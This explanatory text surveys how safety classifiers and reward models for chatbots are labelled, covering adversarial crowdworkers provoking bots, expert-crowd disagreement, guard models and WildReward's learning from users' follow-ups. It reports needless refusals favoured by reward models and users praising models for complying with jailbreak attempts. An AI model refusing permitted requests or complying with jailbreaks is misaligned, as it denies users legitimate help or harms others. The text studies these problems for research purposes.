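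The resulting dataset contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The bots wrote about a third of the offensive messages. If they wrote half of all the messages, roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive. By comparison, crowdworkers later judged 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate. The bots and the filtering differed, but provoking bots is clearly an efficient way to collect offensive replies.

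The researchers also found that the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message in a conversation, presumably because workers learned the bot's weaknesses. Workers who succeeded early in getting unsafe replies were more likely to return.

Revised instructions doubled the odds that a worker would mark the bot's reply unsafe, but raised the odds that the people checking the labels would do so by only about 21%. The independent check was valuable because the workers had been told to provoke unsafe replies and may have been too ready to believe they had succeeded.

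A classifier trained on WikiToxic and Dinan and colleagues' data had an F1 of 60.7 on the new conversations. Adding the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue training data raised it to 80.8. Most of this gain didn't depend on conversational context, since a version given only single messages reached 78.3. F1 fell by 1.5 to 2 points on the three older test sets.

The researchers then used their classifiers to filter a chatbot's replies in provocative conversations. People judged 55% of the replies acceptable without a filter, 87.2% with a classifier trained on the older datasets, and 94.4% with the one trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. This last filter also caused fewer changes of subject in normal conversations than many of the alternatives, so the improvement did not come from blocking more replies of every kind.

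### The retrained BlenderBot 3 classifier

The safety classifier on the BlenderBot 3 website had learned from all these datasets. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues retrained it with the crowdworkers' annotations of real conversations added. This is a separate model from the reward models they trained on mixtures of labels, where adding safety data slightly lowered reward accuracy. The table shows F1 for unsafe messages:

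| Test data | Old classifier | Retrained classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 conversations | 51.42 | 98.44 | +47.02 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 80.48 | 80.49 | +0.01 |
| WikiToxic | 83.96 | 84.36 | +0.40 |
| Dinan and colleagues, standard | 93.64 | 93.84 | +0.20 |
| Dinan and colleagues, adversarial | 86.21 | 78.71 | −7.50 |

Safety was unaffected on three of the four public datasets, but the classifier became considerably worse on the fourth, the adversarial messages. Xu and colleagues nonetheless write that safety on public datasets "remains unaffected".

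The retrained classifier's extra errors are probably offensive messages that it now misses. Both of Dinan and colleagues' sets take their safe messages from the same collection of chats, so if the classifier had started raising many more false alarms, its score on the standard set should have fallen too. Instead, that score rose slightly. If the researchers used the published test sets, which have 300 offensive messages each, and false alarms were equally common on both, the scores imply that the retrained classifier missed about 35 more of the 300 offensive messages in the other set than the old one did.

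That is too many to explain by which messages happened to be in the test. Some of the drop could be chance variation in training, because each classifier has only one result. When Dinan and colleagues trained a conversational classifier five times, its F1 had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much variation, a difference of 7.5 points between two single runs would be unusual but possible.

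The 47-point gain is harder to interpret. The old classifier screened the bot's replies during the deployment, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in a note under their results. Suppose the bot drafted 1,000 unsafe replies and the old classifier blocked 800 of them. The published conversations contain only the other 200. If a new classifier catches 190 of these, it appears to improve detection from 0% to 95%. But if it catches only 700 of the 800 that the old one blocked, it detects 890 of the 1,000, and the real improvement is from 80% to 89%. If it catches only 600 of the 800, it detects 790 in total, slightly fewer than the old classifier.

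The old classifier scored 51 rather than 0 probably because the annotations also cover users' messages, which are inappropriate much more often. The site flagged unsafe messages from users without deleting them from the record, so the old classifier could get those right.

A score of 98.44 is surprisingly high for a task on which people often disagree. It allows only about three errors for every 100 unsafe messages caught. The test may have been fairly easy, perhaps because it included only messages on which all the crowdworkers agreed.

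The retraining very likely helped, since a classifier should learn about a deployment's failures from that deployment's data. To measure how much, a developer could keep the replies that the filter blocks, have people label a random sample of blocked and unblocked replies, and run both classifiers on that sample to compare them fairly.

### When experts and crowdworkers disagree

Anyone who relies on an F1 score assumes that the test labels are right. In *DICES Dataset*, Google researchers Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested how far this holds for safety by collecting an unusually large number of judgements per conversation. From 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, they selected 350 and had 123 raters in the United States each rate all of them. They selected another 990 for 173 raters in the United States and India, and each of these conversations received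 60 to 70 ratings.

For the set of 350 conversations, the researchers recruited similar numbers of raters from each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Raters answered 16 questions about the bot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's label for the reply was "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104.

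One of Google's trust and safety specialists also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others verified the label. These specialists write labelling guidelines and oversee safety tests. Developers normally treat such "gold" labels as the truth and use them to check crowdworkers.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the two kinds of label:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
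|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

They disagreed about 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the experts were stricter. If the experts are right, the crowd's vote detected only 40% of the unsafe conversations and had a balanced accuracy of 66%. More voters would hardly help, because a vote of 104 people has already averaged out most individual mistakes. (The researchers had chosen provocative conversations, half of them unsafe according to the experts, so disagreement in ordinary chats would probably be lower.)

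Some of the disagreement concerns rules that the crowd had little reason to know. In one conversation, a user talks happily about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the bot joins in. The experts marked this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the rules differ between US states. Cross-rater reliability, which measures agreement between two groups and is 0 when they agree no more than chance, was only 0.13 for violations of company policy, compared with 0.31 for harmful content and 0.40 for political affiliation.

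Unfamiliar rules don't fully explain the disagreement between the experts and the crowd. Experts cited bias about inherited characteristics in 24.6% of cases, and the crowd in 11.6%. For bias about gender or sexuality, the figures were 11.5% and 2.8%. Agreement was especially low on conversations about gender and sexism, at 0.08. The crowd's ratings of these conversations were fairly consistent, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters held a different view from the experts rather than being confused.

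### Differences between groups of raters

Agreement with the experts differed little between demographic groups. It ranged from 0.16 for White raters to 0.22 for Latine raters, from 0.18 to 0.23 across age groups, and from 0.19 for women to 0.21 for men. The margins of error for the ethnic groups mostly overlap.

Differences on a single conversation could be much larger. In one, the user refers to lynching and the bot replies cheerfully. 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters judged it unsafe. With only 23 Black and 25 White raters, the gap between those two groups is barely larger than chance would explain, and the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration. Still, a developer who recruited raters from only one group would probably have recorded the reply as acceptable if that group was White and as unsafe if it was any of the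 other three.

Wang and colleagues suggest using experts' labels for questions of policy and crowdworkers' labels for more general ideas of safety. They argue that experts know the company's policies and tolerance for risk, while crowdworkers know what people in their own communities find hurtful, which a few specialists can't know for everyone.

This is sensible where the question is clearly of one kind. But for a message like the lynching one, a company's rule, the majority's reaction and the reaction of the people most affected could all differ, and someone at the company still has to choose whose judgement to follow.

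### Majority votes and the full range of opinion

A developer with several ratings per message can reduce them to a majority vote or train on all of them. Suppose seven out of ten raters call a message an attack. A majority vote gives it a label of 1, the same as if all ten had agreed. Using all the ratings gives it a label of 0.7, which trains the classifier to predict the share of raters who see an attack.

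Wulczyn and colleagues compared training on majority labels with training on the full range of ratings, using four simple classifiers and the Wikipedia comments. All four did better with the full range. For the best one, the rank correlation between its scores and the share of raters who saw an attack rose from 0.59 to 0.68. This is unsurprising, because a majority label records only whether that share was above half.

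The classifiers also became better at predicting the majority's verdict. Their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, rose from 95.9% to 96.6% for the best classifier and by 0.1 to 0.9 points for the others. These gains are small, but they cost nothing extra once a developer has paid for ten ratings.

Keeping all the ratings also lets the developer choose the threshold later. A service for children might block anything that at least 20% of people would find unsafe, while a tool for novelists might block only what at least 60% would. A developer who keeps only the majority vote can't recover these percentages.

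Majority voting can also distort what the classifier learns. Suppose 30% of people would call a certain type of message unsafe. If three raters judge each message, the majority will call it unsafe only 22% of the time, so a classifier trained on majority labels learns to predict 22% instead of 30%. Training on the individual votes gives the right figure, even with few raters per message, provided there are many similar messages.

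Testing is more demanding, because three votes give little information about how divisive a particular message is. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated different ways of dividing a labelling budget between items and raters, partly with the DICES data. Labelling more items was generally better than adding raters for testing agreement with the majority, but more raters per item, often more than ten, worked better for testing whether a model captures the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough for reliable comparisons if the developer divided them well.

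The best argument for majority votes is that they remove many careless mistakes, whereas a distracted rater's click counts as an opinion in a label of 0.7. The DICES researchers had to discard 15% of their raters, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error. A majority label is also easier to explain to the people whose messages a filter blocks. But neither a majority vote nor a single percentage shows whether the 30% who object are scattered across the population or mostly belong to the group being insulted.

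### Where current classifiers get their labels

Most recent safety classifiers are language models, often called guard models, and many of their labels come from other language models. In *Recipes for Safety* (2020), Xu and colleagues tried a simple version of this by labelling a large amount of conversation with their best classifier and training a new one on those labels. Average F1 over four test sets fell from 81.6 to 79.9. Adding human labels from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue instead raised it to 85.4. A classifier trained on an earlier classifier's labels repeats its mistakes, and the conversations labelled this way contained no deliberate attempts to provoke a bot.

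Developers now use a much stronger model as the annotator and give people the difficult cases. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a training set that began as 1.9 million examples from existing datasets, whose creators had defined safety differently. The language model GLM-5.1 relabelled them all by working out first the user's intention, then the type of risk, and finally whether the message was safe. The developers compared its labels with the original ones, then used repeated voting and expert checks. They kept about 450,000 prompts and 361,000 replies, with a category for borderline cases. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar process, in which people adjudicate after two phases of relabelling.

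Models can also write the reasons for a label. According to *GSPR* (2025), the developers of GuardReasoner collected 127,000 examples from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o write 460,000 reasoning steps for them.

Checks on such labels can be small. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two computer science students reviewed 128 examples from a guard model's training data. One agreed with every label and the other with all but one. Even with no errors in 128 examples, the true error rate could be about 2%. More importantly, accepting a label that comes with an explanation is easier than reaching the same verdict independently, and two students in the same field may share blind spots. Their near-perfect agreement with the labels doesn't mean that a group as varied as the DICES raters would also agree with them.

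Some developers build the disagreement into the classifier. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts controversial messages as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. In one test, switching from strict to loose lowered the largest model's F1 from 92.1 to 74.8. The smallest model, with less than a tenth of the parameters, scored 90.2 in strict mode. The definition of "unsafe" therefore affected the score far more than model size did.

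### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier trained only on labelled examples has to infer the rule behind them. When the rule changes, people have to relabel the data and the developer has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that take a written policy as input with each message and reason about whether the message violates it. A gaming forum, for example, could use a policy about cheating and revise it the same day, without retraining the model. *UniGuard* (2026) includes two other models that take written policies, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, among its baselines.

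These models still depend on human labels. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The experts taught the model how to interpret policies in general, and the developer supplies the particular policy. This deals with the problem that crowdworkers may not know a company's rules. The company still has to decide on those rules, though, and vague rules leave hard cases to the model.

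OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform this approach. Reasoning about every message is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on sensitive subjects and runs the reasoning model only on those.

In OpenAI's own test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. This test is much stricter than the one on which the BlenderBot 3x classifier scored 98%, because a model had to apply several policies to each message and got credit only if every verdict was right. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

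### Fewer labels from experts

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), summarises Google's comparison of crowdworkers' and experts' labels as training data for a language model. The researchers replaced about 100,000 crowdworker labels with 250–450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds. The model's agreement with experts improved by 55–65%.

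Better labels are only part of the explanation. The researchers also concentrated the experts' labelling on examples near the boundary, where the model had most difficulty, much as Dinan and colleagues' workers searched for messages their classifier got wrong. Separating the two effects would require a comparison using the same examples. The test also measured agreement with experts, which favours a model trained on expert labels. On the DICES conversations, a model that learned to agree with Google's specialists would have contradicted the majority of a diverse crowd about a third of the time.

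## Labels inferred from the user's next message

Most users never press a feedback button, but many write another message, which often shows what they thought of the last reply. "That's not what I asked," for example, is a complaint. *Implicit feedback* is approval or disapproval inferred from a user's next message, and it can be much more common than explicit feedback. Peng and colleagues found that about 18% of follow-up messages in a sample of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models clearly expressed approval or disapproval, whereas BlenderBot 3's users gave explicit feedback on fewer than 5% of its messages.

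A person, a rule or a language model first labels whether the user was pleased with the reply, based on the user's next message. The reward model then learns to predict that label from the conversation and the reply alone, because it has to score replies before the user has seen them.

### Early attempts with chatbots

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated the user's satisfaction at each turn. To train the estimator, crowdworkers chatted with the bot and rated its replies from 1 to 5. The researchers counted 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, and dropped the 2s to keep the classes distinct. They trained the estimator on only 1,000 examples. A user response such as "What are you talking about?" is easy to interpret, while the bot's message alone gives little indication of whether the user will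 like it.

If the estimate was above 0.5, the bot saved the user's message as an example to imitate. If it was below 0.5, the bot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were replies that the bot could have used word for word. Training on either kind of example improved the chatbot, and training on both improved it most. However, the users were paid crowdworkers, who may tolerate such questions better than the public does.

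Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried cruder labels that need no human annotation. They labelled 3.1 million bot messages from the BlenderBot 3 deployment as good or bad based on a simple property of the user's next message, such as its length. They trained a classifier on each kind of label and used it to pick one of 20 candidate replies from a smaller BlenderBot model. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the chosen reply minus the share in which they preferred the original model's.

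| A reply counts as good if the user's next message | Lead over original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| exists | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The classifier that predicted whether users would write back raised the share of controversial replies from 17.0% to 24.5%, possibly because people answer when someone provokes them. The joy classifier lowered the share from 17.0% to 8.5%. All the percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per version. With so few replies, the drop is probably real, the rise is borderline, and the differences in unfriendliness could be chance.

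### What people write to language models

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for missing information. WildChat gave people free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, so more of its conversations are tests.

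Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for the full list. All three are well above the 0.40 between BlenderBot 3's users and the crowdworkers. It seems easier to tell whether a user was displeased than whether a reply was bad, although two colleagues who had read the same guidelines would probably agree more than strangers anyway.

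GPT-4o-mini was much less reliable. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Liu and colleagues give its accuracy as 41.6% for feedback against no feedback, and 55.4% for positive, negative or neither. These figures can't come from the same set of answers, because any message correctly labelled positive, negative or neither is also correctly labelled as feedback or not. The exact error rate is therefore uncertain, but labels from this model would have been very noisy. Peng and colleagues used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and found most of its positive and negative labels correct in a sample they checked by hand.

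How often feedback appears depends heavily on how it is defined. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They counted a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because the first plot hadn't fully satisfied the user. Peng and colleagues told their model to label a message neutral unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

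Using praise as a positive label is risky for safety. From each collection, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and ran an automatic toxicity scorer on them. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Users tended to praise the model for complying with requests it should have declined. In LMSYS, many of the praised prompts were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training, and the praise encouraged the model to continue. A reward model trained on this praise would learn to score harmful replies highly.

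Liu and colleagues also checked whether refusals were causing the complaints. About 2.5% of the LMSYS replies and fewer than 1% of the WildChat replies were refusals, and refusals were no more common among disliked replies than among praised or random ones. The researchers concluded that users mostly complain about poor answers.

### Whether complaints help a model improve

A complaint can also say what was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information was useful by having GPT-4o-mini write new replies to 20,000 requests whose original replies had drawn complaints. It either saw the complaint or started afresh from the request. They then trained two small language models on the results. The table gives the scores for WildChat:

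| Training replies | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, written afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Disliked replies, written afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Disliked replies, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users state exactly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow their requests less closely. They also tried a simpler method that makes praised replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. With the LMSYS data, this method left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged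 and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3, while Mistral improved slightly.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results underrate feedback because model judges can't recognise the improvements. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. When revising the answers, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of these errors without feedback and 81% with simulated feedback. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash improved from 86% to 96%. Qwen3-8B still fixed about 60% when told only that the answer was wrong.

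The researchers then took cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which revision was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct one only 55% of the time, perhaps because a model that can't find an error without help also can't recognize when it has been fixed. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right 88% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, but only 72% where it had needed feedback.

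The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Feedback raised the share of problems that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 70% to 89%, and the judge preferred the successful revision only 34% of the time. But a problem counted as fixed if a language model judged that the revision addressed the complaint. This favours revisions written with access to the complaint, even if the complaint was mistaken. When people checked a sample of these judgments, the kappa was only 0.24. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also discarded about half of the complaints because they reflected one user's wishes, such as a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

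Liu and colleagues' figures partly support this explanation. When a reward model was given only the original WildChat request, it scored the reply written using the complaint higher than the one written without it just 9% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, this rose to 44%, still less than half. Withholding the complaint from the reward model therefore explains most of the disadvantage, but not all of it.

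It is also possible to learn from follow-ups without labels. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, calculate how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of a reply is, first from the conversation $x$ alone and then with the user's follow-up $o$ added to the prompt:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

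Here $y_i$ is the token and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 0.4 to 0.05, $A_i$ is $\ln(0.05/0.4) \approx -2.08$, and training makes "water" less likely. Training may still make "YES" more likely, whereas a single "bad" label would apply to the whole reply.

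Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations this way raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, although its score on a set of difficult prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The main benchmarks didn't test refusals. If a user objected to a justified refusal, training on that objection would presumably make the model less likely to produce the words of the refusal too.

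### How WildReward labels replies

Peng and colleagues' reward model, WildReward, learns entirely from follow-ups in WildChat. In their sample of 10,000, gpt-oss-120b classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. Most of the neutral messages were simply new requests. A reward model needs examples of good replies as well as bad ones, so the researchers looked for weaker signs of approval and used five labels:

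| Label | Example of a follow-up | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

When a user's follow-up is unclear, the labelling prompt allows gpt-oss-120b to assess the quality of the reply instead, and to label a very good reply as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Labels assigned this way record a language model's assessment, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that such assessments can miss what the user knew.

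To find more positive examples, the researchers relabelled a neutral follow-up as positive if the same user had expressed approval within two turns and the messages were similar in meaning. They had checked 20 such cases, and 90% supported the relabelling. The change added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They also corrected some labels on refusals and discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 training items. These figures imply that roughly 55,000 were positive and 131,000 negative.

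Many of the negative labels probably don't mean that the reply was bad. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the follow-ups in 15,000 of these items into separate points. Only 19% of the points were things that any good answer to the original request had to include. Another 43% were optional refinements, such as a kitchen analogy, and 38% gave no usable direction, for example because they were new requests. Some of the 38% may have been praise, which doesn't ask for a change. A second language model produced nearly the same percentages. A clear explanation may therefore get a label of 2 because the user then asked for an analogy, even though it did everything the user had originally asked for.

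Li and colleagues also compared real users with a language model simulating users. In the real conversations, 50% of tasks had feedback that was relevant, specific and actionable, compared with 97% in the simulated ones. Methods tested only on simulated users will therefore probably do worse with real users.

### From four labels to one score

The four remaining labels have a natural order, so Peng and colleagues train WildReward with *ordinal regression*. The model answers three yes-or-no questions about each reply: is the label above 1, above 2 and above 3? The loss adds up the binary cross-entropy for the three answers:

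$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{I}(y>k)\log P(y>k) + \big(1-\mathbb{I}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the label, and $\mathbb{I}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The score is the expected label:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

Suppose the bot again recommends *The Thing* to a fan of *Alien*, and the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The score is $1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6$, between a correction and positive engagement. If the user writes "Great, is there a book of it too?", the label is 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, and the loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.6 - \log 0.9 = 0.72$. If the user corrects a detail, the label is 2 and the loss is 1.13. If the user rejects the recommendation outright, the label is 1, the correct answers are all no, and the loss is 3.32. The further the label falls below the score, the more training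 lowers the score.

Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, WildReward scores each reply separately on a fixed scale from 1 to 4, so a developer can set one minimum score for all conversations. On 948 other WildChat replies, it was much better than reward models trained on pairs at separating replies users had liked from those they had disliked. But the test labels came from a process similar to the one that produced its training labels, which gave WildReward an advantage.

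WildReward's scores are also a good guide to how likely it is to be right when it compares two replies. Peng and colleagues converted the gap between the two scores into a probability of being right. On average, that probability was 2.8 percentage points away from the actual accuracy, compared with 8.8 points for ArmoRM, a model trained on pairs. When they kept only the comparisons with a gap of at least 0.2, about half of them, WildReward was right 87% of the time. A developer could send the other half to a stronger model or to people.

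### Benchmark results and the number of users

The next table compares the two versions of WildReward with the best of eight other reward models on each test. In every test, the model has to recognise the better reply.

| Benchmark | WildReward 4B | WildReward 8B | Best of eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.6 | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 82.0 | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 77.0 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
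| RM-Bench, hard | 68.6 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 61.1 | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward did best on factual correctness and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore length and style. One reason may be that users complain about long, polished answers that turn out to be wrong. WildReward was well behind on RewardBench. It came in the middle on the test of human preferences, which is a little surprising for a model trained on users' reactions.

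Some of its success may come from the base model rather than the labels, since both versions start from Qwen3, while the other models use older language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Peng and colleagues didn't train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs for comparison, so it is unclear how much Qwen3 itself contributed. Still, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained without human-annotated pairs, was competitive with models of 70 billion.

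The researchers also compared pairs of equal-sized training sets, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size, the model trained on more users did better. This may be because each person has habits and favourite topics that a model could mistake for general preferences. The result complicates user-based filtering, which needs many labels from each person.

Peng and colleagues also used the 8B version's method to train a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, on its own highest- and lowest-scoring replies. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM scored the replies. None of the six benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

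### How 572 labels changed the treatment of refusals

Peng and colleagues found users' complaints about justified refusals while checking labels by hand. To find the rest, they had gpt-oss-120b reread the replies labelled 1 or 2 and decide whether the model had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. They corrected about 572 labels, only 0.3% of the training items.

They then trained the 4B model without this step, without the extra positive examples, and without either. The figures are percentages of correct choices on the normal part of RM-Bench. In the last two columns, the reward model chooses between a refusal and an answer to the same request.

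| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without refusal corrections | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without extra positive examples | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without either | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

The corrections changed the results for chat, maths and code by at most one point, but they reversed the model's behaviour on sensitive requests and made it favour needless refusals more often.

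So few labels can have such a large effect because they provide much of the model's training data on refusals. The other 185,000 or so items are mostly about topics such as code and essays. Suppose the data contain 800 refusals that users complained about, 572 of them justified. Before the correction, all 800 are labeled negative, so refusing looks like one of the worst things a chatbot can do. If the correction makes the labels of the 572 justified refusals positive, more than 70% of the 800 are positive, compared with about 29% of all training items, so refusing now looks like one of the best kinds of reply.

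Refusals are also easy to recognise. Most contain an apology and a phrase such as "I can't help with that", so a language model needs few examples to learn how people react to them. Wrong answers have much less in common, so a few hundred labels on faulty code would teach the model little about mistakes in history essays.

The test also depends only on which of the two replies scores higher. If a refusal scores 2.0 and the harmful answer 2.2, the model is marked wrong, but it would be marked right if training raised the refusal's score to 2.3. When many pairs are this close, a small change in the scores of refusals can reverse most of the results. The praise for harmful answers that Liu and colleagues found would make the problem worse by raising those answers' scores.

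The drop in accuracy on harmless requests suggests that the corrections raised the scores of refusals in general. If the differences between refusal and answer scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of request, the accuracies imply that refusals gained about 1.9 standard deviations relative to answers on sensitive requests and about 1.3 on harmless ones. By this estimate, most of the change was a general increase in refusal scores, and the rest was a better ability to tell when refusing is right.

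A developer could adjust that bonus by adding a constant, positive or negative, to the score of every refusal. Under the same assumption, if the constant were chosen to make the two accuracies equal, both would be about 74% for the uncorrected model and about 83% for the corrected one. The corrected labels therefore improved the model's judgement, but by less than the rise from 28.5% to 90.4% suggests.

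Refusals also changed when Peng and colleagues altered data with no obvious connection to them. Removing the extra positive examples lowered accuracy on cases where refusing is right from 90.4% to 68.3%. But when the refusal corrections were already missing, removing those examples raised it from 28.5% to 39.7%. They report one result for each version, so part of this could be chance variation in training. They also describe the comparison inconsistently, once as leaving the corrected items out and once as leaving the complaints in with their negative labels. Either way, a developer would need to retest refusals after every change to the training data.

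The 572 corrected labels are only about 0.4% of WildReward's negative labels, which fits Liu and colleagues' estimate that fewer than 1% of WildChat replies are refusals. Refusals cause few of the complaints, but how a reward model scores refusals depends on how users react to them. If five refused users complain, another twenty ask about something else and nobody says thank you, dropping the neutral messages leaves only negative labels. Refusals are so rare that few other examples can outweigh these labels.

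Liu and colleagues' comparison of disliked and other replies can't rule out such a bias. Each WildChat sample of 1,000 contained fewer than ten refusals, so refusals could have been twice as common among disliked replies without the difference being distinguishable from chance.

User-based filtering wouldn't remove such a widely shared bias, which also appeared in a reward model that Meta trained to predict heart reactions. Peng and colleagues had to bring in a judgement from outside the conversations, so they prompted gpt-oss-120b to treat requests involving illegal acts, violence, self-harm, sexual content, personal information or hate speech as harmful. If a novelist complains that the model won't write a violent scene, this prompt could override the complaint and lead the reward model to learn that the refusal was good.

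## One score, or separate scores for helpfulness and safety

The same refusal is a good reply to someone who asks how to poison a neighbour's dog and a bad one to someone who asks how to kill a frozen Python process. A reward model takes the request as input along with the reply, so a single score could in principle be high in the first case and low in the second, but improving it on one kind of request often makes it worse on the other. Adding safety datasets to the BlenderBot 3x labels raised safety accuracy but lowered reward accuracy, and correcting WildReward's refusal labels made it favour needless refusals more often.

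A developer can also train one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. The helpfulness and harm labels then no longer conflict during training, but the developer has to decide how to combine the two scores.

### Training one model on both kinds of label

In 2022, Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and safety. Their crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in some conversations and the more harmful reply in others, and each conversation continued from the reply they picked. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to get better as they went on, while conversations meant to provoke harm tended to get worse. When the harmful-reply choices were used for training, the less harmful reply counted as the better one.

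The researchers trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They tested seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below 50% on the other.

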